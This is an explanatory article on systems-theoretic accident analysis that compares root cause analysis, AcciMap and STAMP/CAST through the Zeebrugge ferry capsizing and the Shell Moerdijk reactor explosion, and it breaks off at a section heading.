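# Systems-theoretic accident analysis: STAMP, CAST and AcciMap

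## From root causes to control structures

Systems-theoretic accident analysis is a family of methods for explaining how a whole organization, from equipment and operators up to managers and regulators, failed to keep a dangerous process within safe limits. The main ones are AcciMap and CAST. AcciMap is a kind of diagram that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997. CAST is a procedure for applying STAMP, the accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT published in 2004. Analysts have used these methods on ferries, chemical plants, airliners and hospitals, and lately on AI systems.

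An accident, in this literature, is an unplanned event that produces a loss: death, injury, damage or some other outcome that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. Every investigator has some idea, stated or not, of how accidents happen. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, call this idea an accident model and point out that its assumptions shape the investigation's procedure and therefore its results. An investigator who assumes that accidents come from component failures, for example, will mostly find component failures. The dispute between the older and newer methods is therefore largely about which accident model to use.

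### Working back from an event

The most familiar model is the chain of events, in which each failure or error causes the next until the last one causes the loss. In the 1930s the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich pictured it as five dominoes: a person's social environment, a fault in the person, an unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. In his model, removing any one of the earlier dominoes prevents the injury.

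Root cause analysis (RCA) is a family of investigation methods that trace an event back to the underlying cause or causes that somebody should correct. *Conduct Incident Investigations*, a worksheet from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, gives the example of a worker who slips and sprains an ankle. The investigator starts with a timeline in which a compressor motor begins to leak, oil spreads across the utility room floor, nobody notices, and the worker walks in and falls. The investigator then asks "why?" as many times as necessary. The worker fell because of a puddle of oil, which came from the compressor. The leak went unnoticed because nobody inspected the compressor regularly, and nobody inspected it because management had cut the maintenance budget and told the maintenance staff to look after production equipment only.

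Next the investigator sorts the answers. *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025), a European Commission guide, suggests three layers of immediate, underlying and root causes. Here the puddle would be the immediate cause, the missed inspections the underlying cause and the budget decision the root cause. Other schemes sort by subject, under headings such as equipment, staff, team and management. The last step is to list corrective actions, and what they can prevent depends on the layer they address. Mopping the floor and telling the worker to be careful deals only with this puddle. Putting the compressor back on an inspection round deals with the next leak from that machine, and restoring the maintenance budget might deal with leaks nobody has foreseen.

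Serious accidents call for a more elaborate procedure, but the logic is the same as in the puddle example. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, has a ten-stage procedure in which the team draws a flow diagram of events, lists what it doesn't yet know, interviews staff, redraws the diagram, adds a second diagram of causes and effects, and writes action statements.

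### Holes in the defences

The Swiss cheese model led investigators to look for causes further up the organization. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors by the psychologist who devised the model, describes a hazardous system as having many layers of defence: alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and anaesthetists, and written procedures. Every layer has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and harm follows when the holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which are lasting effects of decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers. A latent condition can lie dormant for years, but a manager can find and fix it before anyone gets hurt,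 whereas the specific unsafe act that will combine with it to cause harm is hard to foresee. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), the model took about ten years to develop, John Wreathall directly influenced it, and Rasmussen took part in the debates surrounding it. Although the model's main lesson is about organizations, Wong and Pawlicki still class it as a chain-of-events model because the accident passes through the layers in a line.

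### Four objections

Rasmussen and Leveson think the chain itself is the problem, because nothing in it marks the first link. OSHA's fifth "why?" ends at a budget cut, but managers cut budgets for reasons too, and an investigator could go on to the owners, the market or the tax code. *The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, a 2016 fact sheet that OSHA issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), uses almost the same puddle example but gives a different root cause, the employer's lack of an effective program for inspecting and repairing equipment. Neither answer is wrong, but the two analyses stop in different places. Rasmussen observes in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding causes after the fact depends on a pragmatic rule for when to stop. Leveson concludes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that what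 an investigator calls the root cause depends on this stopping rule, and that an investigator who wants someone to blame tends to stop at a suitable person.

Analysts also choose the causal links between events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft toward mountains. The request and the entry are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how the first led to the second. They include a cross-check the crew skipped, a chart and a computer that used different identifiers for the same beacon, an airline that had not trained pilots on duplicate identifiers, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the sequence, and the choice among them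 largely determines who will have to change.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why the chain so often ends at an operator without assuming that investigators are lazy or vindictive. People almost never follow written instructions to the letter, even in nuclear power plants, because whoever wrote the instructions could not foresee the workload and the other tasks going on at the same time. When civil servants do follow every rule, it is a form of strike. So after any accident, an investigator can easily find somebody who broke a rule, usually by doing what everyone there normally did. Accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases. If Rasmussen is right, that figure at least partly reflects where investigators stop. Leveson found the same habit in reports on aerospace accidents involving software. Most went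 no further than assigning blame, usually to the operators, and did not examine why the operators had acted as they did.

Rasmussen's next objection is more serious because it applies even when the analyst has the chain of events right. People have some freedom in how they do their work. They use it to save effort, managers press them to save money, and over time the whole organization moves toward the edge of safe operation. Backup defenses hide this movement, because when several protections guard against the same danger, breaching one of them has no visible effect. Eventually an ordinary variation in someone's behavior sets off the accident. Rasmussen argues that if a safety measure had blocked that particular trigger, another would very likely have set off an accident.

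Leveson's example is the 1984 gas disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. One could call a maintenance worker's failure to insert a metal disk to seal a pipe during washing the root cause, but the company had already turned off the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce. Leveson's claim that something else would have triggered the disaster is counterfactual and hard to test. Her best evidence is that a similar leak had occurred the year before, without the same catastrophic consequences.

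The last objection is that some accidents have no failure to start from. In Leveson's example, a computer at an English chemical plant controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that carried off the heat. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all controls unchanged and sound an alarm. When a signal reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in and the cooling water was only beginning to increase, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

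Low oil in a gearbox did not overheat the reactor, and the computer, the valves and the alarm all worked as their designers intended. More reliable parts would have made no difference, and a backup computer would have frozen the controls too. Whoever wrote the instruction made a mistake about how the parts would affect each other, and an analyst who asks what failed in each part in turn will not find it. Leveson considers most software accidents to be of this kind. Software does not wear out, and in these accidents it does what its programmers intended in a situation where that turns out to be dangerous.

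### What a careful root cause analysis can do

Defenders of root cause analysis have a good answer to much of this criticism. The OSHA and EPA fact sheet defines a root cause as "system-related" and warns that there is often more than one. In an example that Leveson might have chosen herself, a relief-valve system releases flammable hydrocarbons several times without a fire, and the employer blames operator error each time. Then a release ignites and kills several workers. The agencies argue that a proper analysis of the earlier releases would have found the funding cuts behind the malfunctioning instruments, a situation no operator could have corrected. OSHA's *Incident Investigation* guidance likewise tells employers to expect shortcomings in equipment, procedures, training and the safety program in nearly every case. The 2021 version of the Veterans Affairs procedure has similar rules,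 stating that every human error has a preceding cause and that breaking a procedure never counts as a root cause.

An analyst who follows those rules will look for causes beyond the operator. The two camps even divide causes in similar ways. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson's 2026 restatement of her position, separates the events of an accident from the conditions that produced them, and both from the systemic factors above them, such as production pressure or missing feedback, which affect many parts of an organization at once. These categories resemble Wood and Allford's immediate, underlying and root causes. Leveson says her model extends the older one and still covers component failures.

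So the objection about operators is an objection to root cause analysis done badly. It is often done badly. Wong and Pawlicki cite reviews of hospital analyses, many of which stopped at human error. The investigators' employers are partly to blame. Wood and Allford note that a company has little motive to criticize itself, so its investigations typically do not address organizational failings, and changing the method would not obviously fix that.

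Circular causes are a harder problem for the defenders. Wong and Pawlicki give an example from radiotherapy. Frontline staff do something unsafe, partly because their department has given them a flawed procedure, and the procedure stays flawed partly because the staff do not report the trouble it causes. Asking "why?" about either problem leads to the other, and a causal chain cannot represent this loop well.

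### Safety as a control problem

Control engineers have long dealt with circular causes. Rasmussen and Leveson draw their alternative from control engineering and from systems theory, which began about a century ago as an attempt at a science of complexity. Their approach relies heavily on two ideas from systems theory.

Safety is an emergent property, which means it belongs to a whole system and arises from the way the parts interact. In Leveson's example, an engineer can test a valve alone and work out how reliably it opens and closes, but cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

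The other is hierarchy. Complex systems have levels, and each level limits what the level below may do. Legislators pass laws, regulators turn them into rules, companies turn the rules into policies and plans, and staff work to the plans. At the bottom is a physical process that can hurt someone. Together these people, organizations, rules and equipment make up a sociotechnical system.

Feedback control loops connect the levels. For example, a household thermostat is a controller, and the air in the room is the process it controls. Switching the heater on or off is its control action, and the thermometer reading is its feedback. A controller also needs a process model, which is its representation of the process. A thermostat's model is little more than the current temperature and the assumption that the heater warms the room. Leveson, following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, gives four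 conditions for control: the controller must have a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it, and a way to find out its actual state.

If the thermostat hangs on a wall that catches the afternoon sun, its thermometer correctly measures the warm air beside it, the thermostat correctly leaves the heater off, and the room goes cold. No part has broken, but the process model no longer matches the process, and the feedback does not correct it. The same thing happens to people, whose process models are usually called mental models. Leveson mentions major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators relied on a valve indicator that showed whether power had been applied to the valve, not whether the valve had moved.

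Managers and regulators are controllers too, though their control loops are slower. In the puddle example, the company has a safety constraint that its floors stay free of oil. A safety constraint is a limit on the system's behavior that must hold if people are to avoid a hazard, which is a state that can lead to a loss under some conditions. Management enforces the constraint by assigning maintenance staff and monitors conditions through their inspection reports. Cutting the budget let the compressor leak and also ended the reports that would have told management about the leak. As Rasmussen puts it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A five-whys analysis ends with the budget cut, but analysts who treat management as a controller also ask how it could have found out that the cut was a mistake before somebody fell.

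Leveson calls the whole stack of loops the control structure. It includes all the controllers, human and automated, with control actions passing down and feedback passing up. In these terms, an accident means that the control structure did not enforce a safety constraint. Nobody may have set the constraint, a controller may have given the wrong command, the right command may not have been carried out properly, or the feedback may have been late, wrong or missing. Component failures still count, as one of the things the structure should have handled. In the English reactor, the missing constraint was that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to enter, and the fix is to require the software to open the water valve first.

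### How AcciMap and STAMP are related

Rasmussen reached this view through engineering. His group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control and safety systems for industrial plants. From accident records, the group found that it had to study operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and finally the law. His 1997 paper describes risk management as a control task that runs through all these levels. It also contains the first AcciMaps, from work with Inge Svedung, which trace an oil spill from a crashed truck into a drinking-water supply. An AcciMap places the factors that contributed to an accident on levels from the physical scene up to government and links causes to effects with lines.

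STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, followed in 2004. Leveson built it on the upper levels of Rasmussen and Svedung's model, which treated the social and organizational levels as control but still represented events and their effects much as event chains do. She extended the control loops down into the machinery. The earlier model covered how people run a plant and concentrated on what happens after a hazard is released. STAMP adds a second hierarchy for how people design and build the plant, and puts more emphasis on keeping it out of a hazardous state. Leveson also classified the ways a control loop can go wrong, for analysts to check at every level, and thought this was perhaps her most important addition.

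AcciMap and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) are both techniques for analysing accidents. AcciMap is based on Rasmussen's risk management framework, and CAST is based on the theory STAMP. Analysts also apply STAMP through STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which they use to find hazards before an accident happens. A comparison of AcciMap with "STAMP" is therefore nearly always a comparison with CAST.

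## The Zeebrugge ferry disaster and the AcciMap

Rasmussen's 1997 framework drew partly on the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British roll-on/roll-off car ferry, outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on the evening of 6 March 1987. Vehicles drove on and off the ferry through large doors in the hull and parked on a long deck with no walls across it. She left her berth with the bow doors open. As she gathered speed outside the harbour, the bow wave rose into the opening, water spread across the vehicle deck, and within minutes she rolled onto her side in shallow water. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. The official inquiry had confirmed 188 deaths when it reported in September 1987.

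Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, first established what the crew had done. The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, had gone to his cabin after cleaning and maintenance work and slept through the call to stations. The chief officer had to make sure the doors were shut. He thought he saw the assistant bosun heading for the controls, and left for the bridge because company instructions also required him to be there at about the same time. The bosun had been on the vehicle deck too, but did not consider closing the doors part of his job. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light for them. Under the ship's standing orders, heads of department reported to him only if something was wrong. He heard nothing, so he assumed the ship was ready and sailed.

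Sheen then turned to the owners. Closing the doors took less than three minutes, but officers felt under pressure to leave as soon as loading ended, and the company's manager at Zeebrugge had told his staff in writing that he wanted ships away early. In 1983 a sister ship had left Dover with her doors open, also because an assistant bosun was asleep, and had come to no harm. In 1985 one of the company's captains asked for indicator lights on the bridge, and managers ashore treated the idea as a joke. The inquiry found the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun seriously negligent. It also found the owners at fault and said the whole company suffered from "the disease of sloppiness".

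Sheen traced the causes of the Zeebrugge disaster as far as the board of directors without using systems theory. An AcciMap therefore has to show more than that managers contributed to the disaster.

### Decisions that met in one ship

Rasmussen drew a causal tree showing how causes from six areas of activity combined to produce the accident: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling, and the running of the ship. People in each area were trying to do their own job cheaply and well.

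Several decisions reduced the Herald's stability. Her designers had done a stability analysis, but the shipyard added equipment, truck companies routinely sent overloaded vehicles, and passenger staff sometimes let too many people on board. Other decisions changed how she docked. Her builders had designed her for Calais, where ramps reached both vehicle decks at once. Operations managers then moved her to the Zeebrugge route. Zeebrugge had a single ramp that could not reach the upper deck at the highest tides, so the crew pumped water into tanks at the front of the ship to lower the deck to the ramp. The schedule left too little time to empty the tanks before sailing, so she put to sea low at the bow. Time pressure, standing orders and the crew's working patterns had also produced what Rasmussen calls unsafe heuristics, or habits that usually worked, such as assuming that someone had closed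 the doors.

No document or witness from just one of these areas could have explained the capsizing. An investigator could have learned from the stability calculations how the ship behaved with her doors shut and a normal load, from the berth drawings about the ramp, and from a manager's memo about punctuality why the crew was in a hurry. The assistant bosun could explain why the doors were open, but he had no reason to know how much water was in the bow tanks. That water seems to have mattered, since a similar ship had survived the same lapse in 1983. Whether one person's shortcut was dangerous depended on what people in other departments had already decided, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

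Rasmussen concludes that the combination is easy to find afterwards but very hard to see during daily work. The inquiry's evidence supports only part of this. Probably nobody had connected the ballast, the speed and the doors. But two years earlier, the captain who asked for indicator lights had seen the most important part of the problem and told managers who could act on it. Rasmussen's description of sensible people with partial knowledge fits the harbour designers better than these managers, who had the information but laughed at the request and dismissed it.

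His tree also covers more than the accident that happened. The Herald was carrying about 459 passengers that night, well below her limit, so excess passenger numbers cannot have helped to capsize her. He included them because he was mapping the structure of *possible* accidents. This is useful for prevention but can mislead a reader who takes every branch as a cause of the Herald's capsize.

### Levels and boundaries

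The six areas lie side by side, but Rasmussen's framework also has a vertical dimension. Its levels of control run from government through regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers and its staff to the hazardous process. People at each level interpret the rules they receive and add local detail before passing them on, and information should travel back up through work logs, incident reports and safety reviews.

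Of the levels, technology changes fastest, management more slowly, and law slowest. According to the legal scholar Michael Baram, whom Rasmussen cites, American regulators typically need six to ten years to write an adequate detailed rule. Researchers make things worse by dividing the levels among themselves. Lawyers and political scientists study the top, psychologists study the operators, engineers study the machinery, and management theorists compare companies with little regard to whether they run hospitals or banks. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) recall a marine safety official who, after a fire on the ferry *Scandinavian Star*, warned on television that safety at sea might decline because banks and investors were taking over the operation of ships from shipping professionals. Rasmussen and Svedung wanted studies that follow one kind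 of hazard through all the levels.

They studied accidents to supertankers and ferries, including the sinking of the *Estonia* in 1994, and mapped twelve conflicts and weak links between the parties responsible for ship safety. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition made the insurers and national maritime administrations ineffective. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that inspect ships and certify their construction. The societies did not communicate well enough with designers, and neither owners nor societies kept legislators properly informed. At the bottom of the hierarchy, captains received inadequate guidance and had to learn by doing as the technology changed. The controls weakened because each party was adapting to its own commercial situation.

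In his best-known diagram, Rasmussen tries to explain why such adaptation tends to go in a dangerous direction. The diagram shows the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the company fails. Beyond the second, it takes more effort than the staff can or will give. Beyond the third, performance is no longer functionally acceptable, and people may lose control of the process. Within the space, workers keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Pressures to save money and effort push workers away from the first two boundaries and toward the third. If they cross it and cannot reverse the step, an accident may follow.

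At Zeebrugge, an officer could avoid delaying the ship by leaving early instead of staying with the doors for three minutes, and almost always nothing went wrong. The model explains why this shortcut spread without assuming that anyone was reckless.

A company can move normal work further from the boundary of safe operation, but people often adapt by using up the extra margin. Rasmussen gives radar and anti-lock brakes as examples, and warns that a redesign can even reduce safety if it makes loss of control more abrupt. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to cut cost and effort, but only for as long as someone keeps them going. He thinks it more promising to make the boundary visible and give people a chance to learn to work near it. A light on the bridge showing whether the doors were closed would have been a cheap way to make the boundary visible.

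Rasmussen's evidence for migration comes from court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Flixborough, an English chemical plant that exploded in 1974. Such reports can show that cost pressure and eroding practice came before an accident, but many companies work under similar pressure for decades without one, and Rasmussen does not compare them with the organizations that had disasters. The model also includes no way to measure how far a given organization is from the boundary. Migration is a plausible mechanism, and it gives investigators a reason to look for gradual change and the pressures behind it, but the model does not give the probability that an organization under pressure will have an accident.

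### How to draw an AcciMap

An AcciMap combines the levels with the causal tree. The first one, for the oil spill mentioned earlier, has six levels: government policy and budgets; regulators and associations; local government planning and budgets; company planning; physical processes and people's activities; and equipment and surroundings. Near the bottom of the map, a tanker meets a truck blocking a narrow road in snow. The tanker goes into the ditch and hits a roadside boulder, its tank ruptures, and oil runs into a reservoir. Lines lead up from these events to the driver's choice of road, the transport company's schedules and competitive position, the local road-maintenance budget, the tank supplier's design practice, and national transport policy.

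Many of the upper boxes contain a yes-or-no question, such as whether the transport schedules were safe, with an exit for each answer. In a second version, Rasmussen attached small sketches to the regional planner and the transport scheduler to show that each had goals, priorities and limited means. He meant the map to identify people whose ordinary decisions had created the conditions for the accident, so that someone could then study their work. The analysis in Rasmussen and Svedung's book therefore has four phases: analysing the accident, identifying the relevant actors, generalizing, and preparing to study the actors' work. Companion diagrams show who the decision-makers were, where communication between them was strong or weak, and where their interests conflicted.

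The two gave little guidance on how to draw the map, according to *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, a review by Waterson, Jenkins and two other researchers who use the method. Branford, Naikar and Hopkins later published nine guidelines, in 2009, and HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, gives a full procedure in *The AcciMap approach*.

An analyst following the HPOG procedure starts with the evidence from an investigation and fills in the bottom of the map first, with the physical events and what people did. These should already appear in an ordinary cause-and-effect analysis such as the five whys, so this version of the AcciMap extends a root cause analysis upward rather than replacing it. The analyst then looks for factors at the higher levels that contributed to each of these causes and draws lines to connect them. HPOG places a cause at the organizational level if the organizations involved could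 have controlled it, and at the external level if they could not. External causes include government budgets, weak enforcement and market forces.

To count as a cause, a condition, decision or event must pass a counterfactual test, meaning that the accident would probably not have happened without it. An analyst may draw a line from A to B only if B would probably not have occurred without A and no other factor belongs between them. Wording must be specific, so the analyst should write "inadequate training" instead of "training". Boxes at the organizational level and above should not name individuals.

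Finally, the analyst identifies every factor in the finished map that someone could change, control or compensate for, and tries to write at least one recommendation for each. A recommendation has to be practical, specify the change and name the party responsible. HPOG expects some recommendations to be rejected because of cost or duplication.

### Zeebrugge as an AcciMap

The illustrative map below applies HPOG's rules to the inquiry's findings. Neither Sheen nor Rasmussen drew it. The last column shows the factor or factors each cause leads to.

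| No. | Level | Factor | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | External | No rule requires indicator lights for bow doors | 5 |
| 2 | External | Zeebrugge berth has a single ramp that is too low at the highest tides | 9 |
| 3 | Organization | Managers press officers to sail early | 8, 9 |
| 4 | Organization | Instructions require the loading officer to be in two places at once | 8 |
| 5 | Organization | Managers reject a request for indicator lights | 10 |
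| 6 | Organization | Standing orders treat silence as a sign that the ship is ready | 10 |
| 7 | People | Assistant bosun sleeps through the call to stations | 11 |
| 8 | People | Chief officer leaves the vehicle deck before the doors close | 11 |
| 9 | Physical | Ship sails low at the bow, with water still in her tanks | 12 |
| 10 | People | Captain puts to sea unaware that the doors are open | 12 |
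| 11 | Physical | Nobody closes the bow doors | 12 |
| 12 | Physical | Water floods the undivided vehicle deck | Capsizing |

Most of the links are easy to defend. The link from 5 to 10 is strong, because the captain would almost certainly have noticed a working light on the bridge and stopped. The link from 3 to 8 is weaker. The inquiry showed that officers in general felt hurried, but we have to infer that this officer would have waited that evening if nobody had pressed him. The link from 1 to 5 is weaker still, because owners can fit lights that no rule requires, and a company that laughed at its own captain might also have resisted a regulator, although it could not have refused for long.

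The test also removes excess passengers, for the reason already given. Overloaded trucks are a borderline case, since the extra weight made the ship sit lower in the water, but with her doors open at that speed she might well have flooded anyway. The 1983 incident is hard to place because it did not itself cause anything in 1987. The company's failure to act on it mattered, and an analyst would have to add a box for that failure.

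The recommendations are mainly for the owners, who should fit the lights, require a positive report that the doors are shut, rewrite the conflicting instructions, and allow time to empty the tanks. The government should make the lights compulsory. The assistant bosun appears in the map but gets no very useful recommendation, because people will sometimes oversleep and the other changes would protect the ship when they do. The map is better here than a plain list of faults because it shows that factors 5 and 6 would have let the ship sail with open doors regardless of why nobody had closed them.

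All twelve factors come from an inquiry that finished ten years before anyone published an AcciMap. An analyst working from a report can rearrange the investigators' evidence but cannot add interviews they never conducted with harbour planners or government surveyors.

Two of HPOG's rules also move the method away from Rasmussen's theory. One requires every box to state what went wrong, so a map tends to become a collection of failures. Rasmussen argued that people create the conditions for accidents while doing normal work, often well by their own department's standards. His box about competition and priorities contains no accusation. The decision to move the Herald to Zeebrugge mattered a great deal, but it would be awkward to enter it as an error, and the table above leaves it out.

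HPOG also requires every arrow to point down toward the outcome. This makes a map readable but rules out loops, and circular causes were one of the main reasons for abandoning the causal chain. At Zeebrugge, pressure from managers led officers to cut corners. The shortcuts usually worked, and managers who saw ships leaving on time kept up the pressure. An analyst who follows the rule can show the pressure leading to shortcuts, but not the punctual departures sustaining the pressure. The upward flow of information is central to Rasmussen's framework, but he puts it in companion diagrams, which an analyst using only the AcciMap never draws.

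### How far up to go

AcciMap has the same stopping problem as root cause analysis. HPOG concedes that an analyst could in theory follow any chain back to the big bang. The counterfactual test does not exclude remote causes. For example, the Herald would not have capsized if nobody had invented the roll-on/roll-off ferry. The levels do not set a limit either, since HPOG's examples of external causes include historical events and global politics.

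HPOG sets no fixed stopping point, but every chain should reach at least the organizational level. Above that, the analyst should follow it as far as possible, but include only as many factors as a reader needs to understand what happened. The rule about recommendations further limits which factors to include, because a cause that nobody can change, control or compensate for will not lead to any action.

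These criteria exclude the invention of the ferry, because no reader needs to be told about it and nobody can undo it, but they do not settle harder cases. For example, competition among Channel ferry companies helps to explain why managers cared so much about fifteen minutes. No regulator was going to abolish competition, but the company could have compensated for it by putting more time into the schedule. Analysts could therefore cite the guide either for adding a box for competition above factor 3 or for leaving it out.

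So the stopping rule is still a matter of judgment, but an AcciMap makes the choice easier to see than a five-whys analysis does. If a chain stops at a sleeping crewman, a reader will notice the empty rows above him. But an analyst may feel obliged to put something in every row. After nearly any serious accident, the analyst can write "inadequate regulation", and the phrase may reflect the template more than the evidence.

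Rasmussen's purpose suggests another place to stop. If the aim is to find the people whose decisions shape a hazard and study what they know and what they are trying to achieve, the analyst can stop when there are no more decision-makers whose work anyone could usefully study. That would keep the port planners and the government department in the Zeebrugge map and leave out history and the market. But this approach suits a research program with time to interview people better than a company that must produce a report in a few weeks.

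### What analysts do in practice

Waterson and colleagues searched four databases in June 2015 and found 26 studies that had used AcciMaps to analyse accidents. The studies came from ten fields, including aviation, rail, public health, policing and outdoor recreation. Most kept Rasmussen's six levels, sometimes relabelled to suit a hospital or a road, but the number of causal factors ranged from 7 to 71, averaging 38. Some authors added logic gates or a timeline, and others combined the AcciMap with the Swiss cheese model or a standard list of error types.

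The range from 7 to 71 does not by itself show that the method is unreliable, because the accidents and the authors' aims differed. Some authors wanted a one-page overview, and others reconstructed events minute by minute. Measuring how far the method's users agree requires several analysts to work on the same accident, and later sections report such tests. It is more worrying that 15 of the 26 studies did not explain how their authors built the map. Readers of those papers cannot tell what counted as a factor, what criteria the links had to meet or why the chains stopped where they did. In the most common procedure described, one or more authors drew a first version and the others reviewed it. In three studies, experts from the field, such as outdoor activity instructors, also checked the result.

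Branford, whose 2007 doctoral thesis examined the method's reliability and validity, concluded that AcciMap analyses do not always identify the correct causes or the most appropriate corrective actions. The 2009 guidelines were partly a response to this. Waterson and colleagues consider them a considerable improvement on the original instructions, but suggest that worries about reliability and validity may be partly misplaced. Practitioners can start using an AcciMap quickly, people outside the field understand it at a glance, and drawing one leads analysts to connections they would not otherwise have considered. In their view, no method can be general, simple and accurate at once, and the AcciMap gives up some accuracy for the other two. But the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has pointed out that such diagrams quickly become too complicated to follow as factors accumulate, and Waterson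 and colleagues think this may be why the average map has about forty factors.

Their defence is convincing for a map drawn to persuade a hospital or a shipping company that accidents have organizational causes, and they believe researchers use the method partly for this purpose. It is much less convincing for a map drawn by HPOG's procedure, where every cause that someone could change is supposed to produce a recommendation. A ferry company might pay for a new ramp or a new timetable because of one cause on the map, so that cause needs to be correct.

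## The Shell Moerdijk explosion and CAST

On 3 June 2014, operators at Shell's chemical site in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, were restarting a unit after a short maintenance stop. At 22:48 one of its reactors exploded, and a connected vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed up to 800 metres away. Two contractors working opposite the unit suffered bruises and second-degree burns, and a large fire followed.

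The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). The Board is an independent body that investigates causes and does not determine guilt. In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson reanalyzed the Board's evidence for a benchmarking exercise that an EU accident bureau led in 2016 and 2017. She had almost no other information about the accident, so differences between the two accounts are usually due to the method or the analyst. Leveson invented CAST, so the case probably shows the method at its best.

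CAST has five steps: assemble the basic information, model the control structure, analyse each controller's part in the loss, look for flaws in the control structure as a whole, and create an improvement program. Leveson numbers them differently in her Moerdijk analysis but carries out the same tasks.

### The reaction nobody expected

The analyst first names the hazards, states the safety constraints that should have prevented them, and sets out the events. Leveson named two hazards for Moerdijk: exposure of workers or the public to toxic chemicals, and an explosion or fire. The main constraint for the second is that the chemicals must stay under control at all times, so that no reaction can run away. A runaway reaction violates this constraint even if the vessel holds and nobody gets hurt.

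Unit 4800 belonged to a plant that makes styrene and propylene oxide, which are used in plastics and other products. In its two reactors, liquid ethylbenzene trickled down over catalyst pellets and carried away heat, so it had to reach every pellet. Shell had just installed fresh pellets, so the operators had to soak them in circulating ethylbenzene and warm the unit before letting in hydrogen. The explosion happened before they reached the hydrogen step.

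Nitrogen was supposed to help a plate at the top of each reactor spray the ethylbenzene evenly, but too little nitrogen was flowing. In the last hour, the flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor also fell almost to zero twice. Parts of the catalyst stayed dry. As the unit warmed up, ethylbenzene began to react with barium chromate in the pellets. The liquid carried off the heat where the pellets were wet, but the dry pellets became so hot that a second reaction, with copper oxide, began and released gas.

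At 22:16 the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high. A safety device closed the line to the flare, a burner that disposes of surplus gas, to keep liquid out. The gas could no longer escape that way either. In the last two minutes the pressure rose from about 7 bar to beyond the reactor's limit, which was at least 93 bar.

Leveson lists these events in order, much as an ordinary investigator would, but writes questions beside them. Why did nobody foresee the reaction? Did the designers realize that a device for keeping liquid out of the flare would also trap gas in the reactor? Why were people working opposite the unit during a restart? She uses the event list to decide what to ask about the people and organizations above the reactor in the control structure.

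### Who controlled what

The second step is to model the control structure. At Moerdijk a process control computer operated the equipment, and a panel operator and a production team leader supervised the computer. Above them were the plant's operations and safety managers. Shell's corporate level included Shell Projects and Technology, the engineering group that had designed the plant and licensed the design to the site. Dutch regulators oversaw the company. Leveson's diagram also includes the catalyst manufacturer and the emergency services.

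The analyst then describes each controller's responsibility, authority and accountability, which are terms that managers already use. A controller's responsibility is the set of constraints it has to enforce, and its authority is the set of control actions it can take. Accountability depends largely on feedback, which lets the people above find out whether the controller has done its job. The panel operator was responsible for keeping the unit within its limits and had the authority to shut it down with manual trip switches. For accountability, managers relied mainly on audits and on the number of leaks, which had fallen a great deal in recent years but gave no information about what might happen inside an intact reactor.

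Leveson did not know how Shell had divided these responsibilities. She inferred the division from the Board's report, Shell's website and her knowledge of similar plants, and admits that her diagram "almost surely does not match" the real structure. She argues that this hardly matters, because somebody should have had each responsibility, and assigning one to the wrong place would only move a flaw to another part of the diagram. This is a fair defence of her list of what went wrong, but a weaker one of her explanations, which depend on what particular people knew. A department that never received a warning, for example, needs a different remedy from one that ignored it.

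With the structure in place, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. There are four kinds, and all of them occurred at Moerdijk that evening:

- **A controller does something that leads to a hazard.** The panel operator added heat to a reactor that was about to produce far too much of its own.
- **A controller does not do something necessary.** Nobody reopened the line to the flare.
- **A controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.** Heating began before the ethylbenzene had properly wetted the pellets.
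- **A controller continues an action for too long or stops too soon.** Heating went on after the flare line had closed.

The analyst then has to explain each unsafe action. The controller may have had a wrong process model or poor feedback. Two controllers may have acted on the same process without coordinating, or each may have left a task to the other. Controls that were once adequate may also have become inadequate as the equipment, materials or procedures changed. Analysts using STPA look for the same flaws. Researchers have compared STPA with HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method for finding hazards in a design.

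### Equipment and automation

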